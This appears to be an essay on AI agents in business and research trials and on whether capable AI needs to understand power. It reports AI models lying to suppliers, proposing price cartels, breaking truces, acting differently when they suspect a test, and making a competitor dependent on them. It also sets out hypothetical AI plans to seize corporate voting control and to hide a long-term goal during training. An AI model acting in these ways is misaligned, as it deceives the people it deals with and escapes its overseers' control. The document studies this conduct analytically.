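Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have put AI systems in charge of simulated companies, real shops and research teams. The people running these trials can read a system's messages and much of the reasoning it writes before acting, whereas Mintzberg, when he studied human managers, could watch an executive make a telephone call but had to guess its purpose. The written reasoning may be incomplete, but it often shows whether the system considered who controlled what.

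### A simulated vending machine business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, runs one of the longest trials, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It searches the internet for suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It also pays a fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Its score is its bank balance at the end.

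In the trial, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after agreeing on a deal. Others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A model therefore has to judge whom to trust and how far a supplier will lower its price. Andon Labs finds that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. The trial doesn't test organizational politics, because the model has no colleagues or board.

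In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). It bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. It also recalled the paper that describes the test, and suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. These suspicions were partly right, since Andon Labs' description of the test mentions suppliers that cheat or close and customers who want refunds.

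Fable 5.2 may have been bad at judging what suppliers would accept, or it may have bargained half-heartedly because it doubted that they were real. Other tests of recent models have the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. cheema finds the wording of these results confusing and complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behavior changes, so we can't correct for the change. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents on a technical task appeared to be motivated mainly by understanding how they were scored.

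Models in the earliest version of the trial lost track of their own business, a more basic problem than misunderstanding the people they dealt with. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into "meltdown" loops in which they wandered off the task and rarely recovered. These failures didn't occur mainly when the models ran out of room for new text, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

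Models improved quickly. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. By September 2026, Opus 4.6 had fallen to eighth place, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500. A conclusion from the first version that AI systems couldn't run a small business for a simulated year would have been wrong within about twelve months.

### Bargaining and competing

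In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models that each ran alone six times and then competed against each other in four Arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
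|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition reduced every model's earnings. Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share of its earnings, but four games are too few to show that it handled rivals better than the others.

All three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda, and its supplier had refused to sell at $1.00. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

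The trick works only on a supplier who wants to win business from a competitor and can't check the claim, so Opus 5.5 seems to have had a usable idea of what the supplier wanted and knew. A real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice, so the trick may work less well outside the simulation.

The models also thought about their rivals. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that the competitors knew they were all AI systems but saw each other only under human pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

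Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later moved toward a similar arrangement. A model that proposes a cartel has to expect its rivals to respond to the offer and to prices afterward. Very few of the managers in Montgomery and colleagues' studies mentioned this kind of strategic competitive reasoning. The broken truces are harder to interpret, because Opus 5 may have predicted that its rivals would keep their prices high while it undercut them, or it may just have reacted to a bad week.

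The clearest case of modeling power in these trials involves Anthropic's Mythos. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Mythos made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies and could then dictate the competitor's prices.

It is less clear that this sort of behavior improves results. GPT-5.5 won an Arena round by offering lower prices, and Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, called its conduct "basically clean". GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of any model running alone in Andon Labs' September results, and the company says the model never lied. GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six games, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5, and still won.

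Other results suggest that ruthlessness helps. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But models differ in many ways besides their willingness to cheat, so comparing them can't settle whether ruthlessness helps. Andon Labs could run the same model many times and forbid deals with rivals in a random half of the games. Lower earnings in those games would be much better evidence that influence over rivals was valuable.

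### A shop with human employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. It gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so Luna has less power over them than an ordinary manager would.

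etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained and the shop had taken in about $20,000. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the AI. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a $62,000 loss after four months, but that figure may be the money left, not the money lost. Some of Luna's prices were too high. For example, it charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

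Luna had more trouble with discipline. It wrote an attendance policy and then forgot about it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

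Entrepreneur also reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. It posted one employee's salary in a public channel. Another employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers paid attention to it themselves.

Most of these failures to manage people don't suggest that Luna misunderstood who had authority over whom. It had the authority to refuse requests but rarely used it. Forgetting its own policy made this worse, because a manager who doesn't remember the rules can't notice that someone keeps breaking them.

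Nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager and the same budget, so Andon Market can't show how an AI manager compares with a human one. Many new shops lose money in their first months whoever runs them. The trial also doesn't measure any particular model well. Stan says Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that it was running on Claude Fable 5 by July.

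### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's staff would have recognized Luna's leniency from Project Vend, which the company ran with Andon Labs. In that project, a version of Claude named Claudius managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, had better tools for tracking customers and costs, and opened vending machines in New York and London.

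The changes largely eliminated weeks in which the shop lost money. One of the most effective was a procedure that made Claudius look up the price and delivery date before answering a request, instead of offering a low price and an optimistic date. The shop improved even though Claudius understood customers' motives no better than before.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. A human organization can make up for a naive worker by adding a shrewd manager, but Seymour used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

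Both systems were easy to manipulate. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted the claim. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to take back control.

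This is the clearest case in these trials of an AI failing to understand who controlled an organization. Claudius confused choosing a name with choosing a leader, and it didn't consider why someone might exaggerate the number of votes. It separately offered a staff member a job as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month. It was good at finding suppliers, but customers persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

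Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training Claude to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". That would explain the discounts better than it would explain the election. Anthropic's employees were also unusually difficult customers, because many of them enjoyed trying to trick Claudius. It might have done better with ordinary customers, but an AI shopkeeper isn't ready to work unsupervised if a few dishonest customers can ruin the business.

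### A chief executive dismissed by a simulated board

The trial closest to a chief executive's job is one of the oldest. In *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, Mudassir, Munir, Ansari and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, in a simulation of the US car industry. Players designed cars, set prices and managed costs, trying to increase the company's value for as long as possible before a virtual board dismissed them.

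GPT-4o beat the best human players on nearly every measure, including market share and profitability, but was dismissed by the board sooner than the best students were. The simulation included sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand like the one early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The best students had kept inventories low and avoided rigid commitments, while GPT-4o made much the same mistake as the bank executives by continuing to pursue rapid growth after its early success.

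GPT-4o was dismissed because it planned badly for uncertainty. The virtual board was part of a game and had no human directors to flatter, divide or reassure. The simulation therefore can't show whether GPT-4o would have courted real directors, as the chief executives in Westphal's study did. OpenAI has since released far stronger models.

### AI systems as researchers

In research, AI companies report that people still make the most important choices. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI writes that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour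 tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Anthropic reported the same month that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. Both companies benefit from seeming to be ahead, so their claims about progress deserve more suspicion than their admissions about what people still do.

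Outside estimates also suggest that AI has made research much faster without taking it over. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

A researcher can be fast and still have poor judgment. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question, but the original authors rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol.

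Two papers are too few to estimate how often such agents succeed. The original authors knew the questions better than almost anyone, but they may have preferred their own way of answering them. Still, the agents seem to have had trouble judging what colleagues would find convincing, not understanding power. The scientists in *Laboratory Life* had to make the same kind of judgment about their colleagues.

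Anthropic found a similar weakness in a newer model, Mythos 5.2, when it asked teams of experts to use it on demanding scientific tasks. Most participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic's report, as thezvi quotes it, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work.

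An AI system has also had the title of principal investigator. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) had it direct a team of AI agents with different specialties, including immunology and machine learning. Another agent criticized their work. The team was looking for nanobodies, small proteins similar to antibodies, that would attach to new variants of the Covid-19 virus.

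The AI principal investigator chose the specialists, led meetings and summarized what the team decided. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies and designed a series of computer programs to do it. Human scientists then made and tested 92 of the modified nanobodies. Two attached better to recent variants of the virus and still attached to the original. The human researchers wrote only about 1 percent of the words in the discussions.

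The project's results show that an AI system can direct useful scientific work. But people chose the broad goal, paid for the project and ran the physical experiments. The AI principal investigator never had to win a grant, keep a technician from leaving or get space from a dean. The agents were all the same model with different instructions, and none had a career to protect. The AI had the same title as Latour's laboratory head, but its work was closer to that of the collaborator who was free to concentrate on science.

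### Knowledge the systems had but did not use

Some of these systems clearly had more knowledge of power than they used. The best evidence is that the same model behaved very differently in two jobs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to initiate price collusion in five Arena runs. In its reasoning, it called one such plan "technically collusion" but noted that the payoff could be large. In July 2026, when Luna was running on Fable 5, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded the incident as "no issue".

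A model that can weigh the risks and benefits of a secret deal with a rival can probably understand what happens to attendance when a manager never objects. The difference may come from its instructions, since Andon Labs tells models in the simulation that it will judge them only on their bank balance. Luna was also told to make a profit, but it spent its days talking to people, and its training may have encouraged it to please them. Or Fable 5 may understand prices much better than it understands employees.

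Asking a system directly is a rough way to tell whether it lacks knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. When Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its policy and reconsider the case of the employee who was late, Luna reached a conclusion that most managers would find reasonable. This suggests that it could make the judgment but hadn't made it unprompted. An episode from Project Vend is less informative. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, but dropped the plan when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Because the employee supplied the answer, we can't tell whether they already knew the law. Asking them whether the contract was legal would have been a better test.

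Knowledge that appears only after someone asks for it doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness. By that standard, Luna's handling of the late employee is weak evidence of strategic awareness, and Mythos's gaining control over a competitor's supplies is much stronger. Neither system had to understand power on the scale of governments or whole industries.

The failures in these trials will go out of date sooner than the successes, because companies replace their models often. Claudius's mistakes in 2025 show what Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4.0 and 4.5 did with particular tools and instructions, and a later model may not repeat them. But once one model has made a rival depend on it, we know that an AI system can do this, at least in a simulation, even if later models never try.

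## Which conclusions carry over from people to AI systems

AI systems have only recently begun to do managers' jobs, so most of the evidence about open-ended work still comes from people. Applying it to AI means inferring that if people need some ability to do a job, an AI system doing that job will need it too. Carlsmith has the impression that claims like this have a "quite poor" track record.

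Arithmetic is a simple example. Barak and Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that until the 1960s NASA employed highly skilled people, known as computers, to do calculations for its space missions. These people had to follow written instructions and concentrate for hours. A $10 calculator now does the same calculations faster than anyone, even though it can't read or concentrate.

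### Carlsmith's examples, five years later

Carlsmith took his own examples from the AI of 2021, which did some tasks without clearly having the abilities one might have expected those tasks to require. It was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played StarCraft, a video game about war, were doing high-level planning, or any planning at all. Self-driving cars had little broad understanding of what was going on. He adds that inferring abilities from tasks could also mislead us about squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter.

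The examples are less one-sided now. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, apparently without any model of who controls what. But the AI agents that now do all the engineering for some research projects write out much of their reasoning, often including plans. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also cites research suggesting that some systems learn to plan even though their developers never gave them a model of the world.

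The inference still fails, because a system can learn to plan even when its task doesn't require planning. But the first machine to do a task may work very differently from the best one. Carlsmith allows for this by leaving open what methods would emerge if developers greatly improved performance on tasks such as translation.

### Needs of the task and needs of the worker

It is safer to infer that an AI system shares a human worker's need when the need comes from the task rather than from the worker. An autopilot doesn't need sleep as an airline pilot does, but it still needs altitude data to keep the plane clear of mountains.

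Some of what executives know about power also applies to an AI chief executive. If a merger needs the board's approval, the AI has to get it just as a human would. But it might not need to understand the directors. A fixed rule, such as sending every purchase above $1 million to the board, could partly replace that understanding, much as a campaign manager can use the 3/2 rule to decide where to spend money. The rule would fail if the directors started rejecting everything and the system didn't know why.

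Some knowledge of power benefits people in ways that don't apply to AI systems. The executives in Burt and Ronchi's study gained promotions from understanding networks, and Westphal's chief executives protected their pay by courting their directors. An AI system has no salary to protect, so these gains are poor evidence that it would do the job better by modeling power. Goldfarb and Xiao found that companies with higher estimated levels of reasoning were more likely to survive. Despite its weaknesses, this finding carries over better, because an AI-run company could also lose money by entering a crowded market.

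Practice can also replace understanding. A program can play StarCraft repeatedly until it finds what works, but nobody can rerun a merger or an election. A developer could let an AI executive practice on simulated companies, but what it learned about directors would be only as reliable as the simulated directors were realistic.

### What a general agent must learn

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, regardless of its design or training. This is a reason to think that some of what an agent needs depends on the task.

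The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses between at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's probability of success must be at least a certain fraction of the best possible agent's.

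The proof shows how an observer could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a purchasing system is about to place 100 orders with a supplier, and must first choose whether success will mean at least 60 on-time deliveries or fewer than 60. If the system is good at such choices, its choice shows whether it treats the supplier as more or less reliable than about 60 percent. The observer can then vary the threshold to find where the choice changes.

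If an event's true probability is *P*, and the agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, its estimate of the probability of an event with a 50 percent chance is off by at most 10 percentage points. For an event with a 1 percent chance, the error is at most about 2 points, which is smaller in absolute terms but much larger relative to the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible, or as three times as likely as it is. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.2 points for the rare event would require goals of up to about 9,900 steps.

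Boardroom coups and hostile takeovers are rare, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions with a good model of ordinary business and a useless model of the events that decide who controls the company.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action doesn't have to learn these probabilities.

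### Whether the theorem covers power

The theorem applies to power only if power is part of the environment and the agent's goals depend on it. An agent whose states are positions on a Go board has to learn only about the board. But if the states include who controls the budget, and the goals include moving money between departments, the agent has to learn how its actions change who controls the budget. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

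Several of the assumptions fit an office badly. Fixed probabilities are realistic for a machine that jams one time in twenty, but a director who notices the flattery may stop responding to it. We could include the director's suspicion in the state, but then the agent couldn't see the whole state. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about things it can't observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment.

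The theorem also guarantees less than Carlsmith's definition requires. It shows that the agent's behavior encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. It also doesn't always require the agent to know what causes what, which is central to understanding power. Suppose two vice presidents always vote together. An agent can predict both votes without knowing whether one follows the other's lead, and for many goals that is enough. But if one resigns, the agent needs to know who was leading. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt to argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

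The theorem therefore mostly doesn't apply to an AI system that keeps one company's books. A system that many companies could use for almost any business goal, even as their staff and owners changed, would come much closer to needing a model of power. Developers want to sell the second kind of system, so the theorem gives Carlsmith's argument some support, but it can't show how detailed the model of power would have to be.

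### What a model learns from text

Human specialists can be naive about power partly because their time and interest are limited. Latour's collaborator, for example, would have had to give up hours of experiments to deal with officials or drug companies.

A language model is exposed to writing about power whatever its job, because its training text includes biographies of executives, histories of coups, court records and advice on office politics. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while future AI systems would train on about a trillion. They equate that trillion with 5 million years of a worker's reading and listening, though their own figures give about 500,000. Either way, a model used only to check engineering drawings may have been trained on far more text about power than any campaign manager has read.

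A human specialist who doesn't understand power is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI specialist would. If a person can do excellent technical work without that understanding, an AI system probably can too. But the person's ignorance is no reason to expect the same of a system trained on the usual text.

However, a model can't learn from general reading which vice president the chairman trusts. Mintzberg found that most of a manager's information is never written down, and a model trained on every management textbook will still start with no information about a particular office. It has to learn about the office from messages, meetings and mistakes, as a new manager does.

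The trials of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 knew about antitrust law, which it could have learned from text, while Claudius misjudged an employee's motives during the vote on a name. These trials weren't designed to measure knowledge of a workplace, but a researcher could test that directly by giving a model a company's messages, asking it who relies on whom for advice, and scoring its answers as Krackhardt scored employees' maps.

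### Proposals that resemble the protected specialist

Several AI researchers have proposed systems that, like a protected specialist, would be useful with little need to understand power or little chance to learn about it.

Eric Drexler (2019) proposed meeting the demand for advanced AI with many services, each doing a limited task, instead of one general agent. This resembles a company in which engineers, lawyers and accountants do their own work and only the managers worry about the whole. But somebody has to coordinate the services, and Carlsmith warns that they could interact in complex ways and together behave like an agent, even if nobody designed them to. He also thinks many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals, and so don't address whether more ordinary planning agents would be useful.

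Evan Hubinger has described a system that developers would train only on mathematics, science and engineering. Unlike a naive engineer, who reads newspapers and has colleagues, it might have no idea how people gain power. But it couldn't run a company or an election campaign. Even its science might suffer, since the researchers in *Laboratory Life* had to anticipate what would convince their colleagues.

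Keeping an AI system ignorant could also be difficult. Carlsmith points out that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the people who supplied it. The plans of an electrical grid, for example, show which substations a city can't do without.

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, discuss systems that learn to model people's values, preferences or thinking. They want safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without such models, alongside approaches that use them. A system that has learned very little about people is less likely to discover ways to manipulate them.

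The main objection to building AI systems that don't model people is that people need to supervise them. A system whose work has to satisfy human supervisors will probably learn something about them, and giving up that supervision could reduce safety more than the system's ignorance of people would increase it. Competition is another problem. If systems that model people are more useful, a developer who avoids building them will lose customers to one who builds them, unless developers coordinate or one of them is far ahead of the rest.

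### A chief executive built from parts

Carlsmith's composite chief executive, whose parts separately generate, score, judge and divide up plans, shows what can happen when a company combines specialized systems.

Suppose the part that generates plans produces a thousand, and one of them would give the company's AI systems a majority of the voting shares. The part that predicts earnings gives this plan a high score, because shareholders could no longer interrupt a profitable strategy. To score the plan accurately, that part has to represent the effects of controlling the company, but it doesn't make or carry out plans. The part that generated the plan may not represent why it scored well. Neither part is strategically aware by itself, but together they have produced a highly rated plan for gaining power. Only the part that judges whether plans are legal and ethical might reject it.

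Carlsmith emphasizes that this planning is deliberate, because the designers built the parts to plan together. Each part can therefore pass a test for strategic awareness while the whole company fails it.

People could do the work of some parts, including the judging, and Carlsmith thinks this might be a useful check. But a person who approves every plan provides no more protection than a machine that does the same. As the other parts become faster, companies will also have more reason to remove people who slow the system down. Drexler disputes how strong this pressure would be.

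Narrow AI systems are less able to plot on their own, but also less able to notice someone else's plot. In a human company, almost everyone who helps carry out a plan understands something about power. A lawyer who has to draft a share transfer can see what it is for, and may refuse or warn the board. An AI component that only drafts contracts might not recognize that there was anything to object to.

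### Whether leaders need exceptional minds

Barak and Edelman challenge the usefulness argument itself. They divide human jobs according to how soon people can judge the results. Engineers, architects and software developers deliver products that others can evaluate on their merits. Leaders of companies and countries set strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until they have been carried out. They accept that AI may far surpass people at processing information, but they expect this advantage to help much more in jobs like engineering than in leadership.

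One argument is that the distant future is too unpredictable for sophisticated long-term planning to help much. Sophisticated weather models are much better than simple ones over a few days, but the advantage fades as the forecast gets longer. If business is similar, a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers should do about as well as one run entirely by AI. Developers would then have less reason to build systems that take power into account when they plan.

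The evidence comes from the test scores of Swedish men in different occupations. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compiles scores from the tests that nearly all Swedish men took for military service, usually at 18. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
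| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Chief executives of the larger companies earned about three times as much as doctors but had lower cognitive scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent in cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. Even at the larger companies, chief executives averaged only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

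Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, found much the same using records of 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. For every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred men in managerial jobs had a better combination of cognitive ability, personality and height than this median but didn't run a large company during the seven years of the study.

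Barak and Edelman's table leaves out the leadership scores, on which chief executives of the larger companies rank above doctors and lawyers, and academics rank well below all of them. Psychologists gave these scores after interviewing the young men about topics such as taking responsibility, persistence and coping with stress. Adams and colleagues also found that a man's interview score was a better predictor than his cognitive score of whether he would become a chief executive. Neither score measures how well someone understands who controls what, but companies do seem to select leaders for some ability other than raw intelligence, and an AI system might have that ability too.

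The scores also describe the people who get the top job, who may not be the people who would do it best. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but doubt that firms paying such high salaries would keep making this mistake. Even if they are right, the Swedish data cover only differences between people. An ability that adds little between the top 17 percent and the top 1 percent could still add a great deal in a system that has far more of it than any human.

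One reader of the essay objected that showing that most long-range strategies fail isn't enough, because an AI system would need to find only one that gave it a significant advantage. Another rejected the essay's division of jobs by time horizon, pointing out that scientists also pursue long-term programs and that many companies think mainly about the next quarter. The reader's example from science was Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which nobody knew would work until Perelman completed it.

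Some of the technical evidence is also dated. Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it widely to train AI agents for longer tasks, and models can now run a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. A real company is much less predictable, though, so the central claim about diminishing returns could still be right. The claim also fits what many experienced managers told Montgomery and colleagues about the uncertainty surrounding competitors.

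Diminishing returns limit how much a leader gains from a better model of power, but a leader with no such model could still lose a lot. Barak and Edelman's alternative is an AI adviser that simulates decisions for a human leader. In their example, it advises selling a product at a loss to gain market share. This is good advice only if competitors don't match the price, so the adviser would need some model of those competitors. Under Carlsmith's definition, it would still not be strategically aware if it only produced plans on request and did not choose its outputs to achieve an objective of its own.

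A commenter in *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, an Alignment Forum discussion of the essay, warns that a system trained for short tasks might happen to acquire a long-term goal, then do those tasks well so that training doesn't change the goal. Its developers would see an excellent specialist and couldn't tell from its good work whether it was planning around power. This danger doesn't depend on who makes the better chief executive. Human specialists can hide their ambitions too, but they don't have to do their jobs well to stop an employer from changing what they want.
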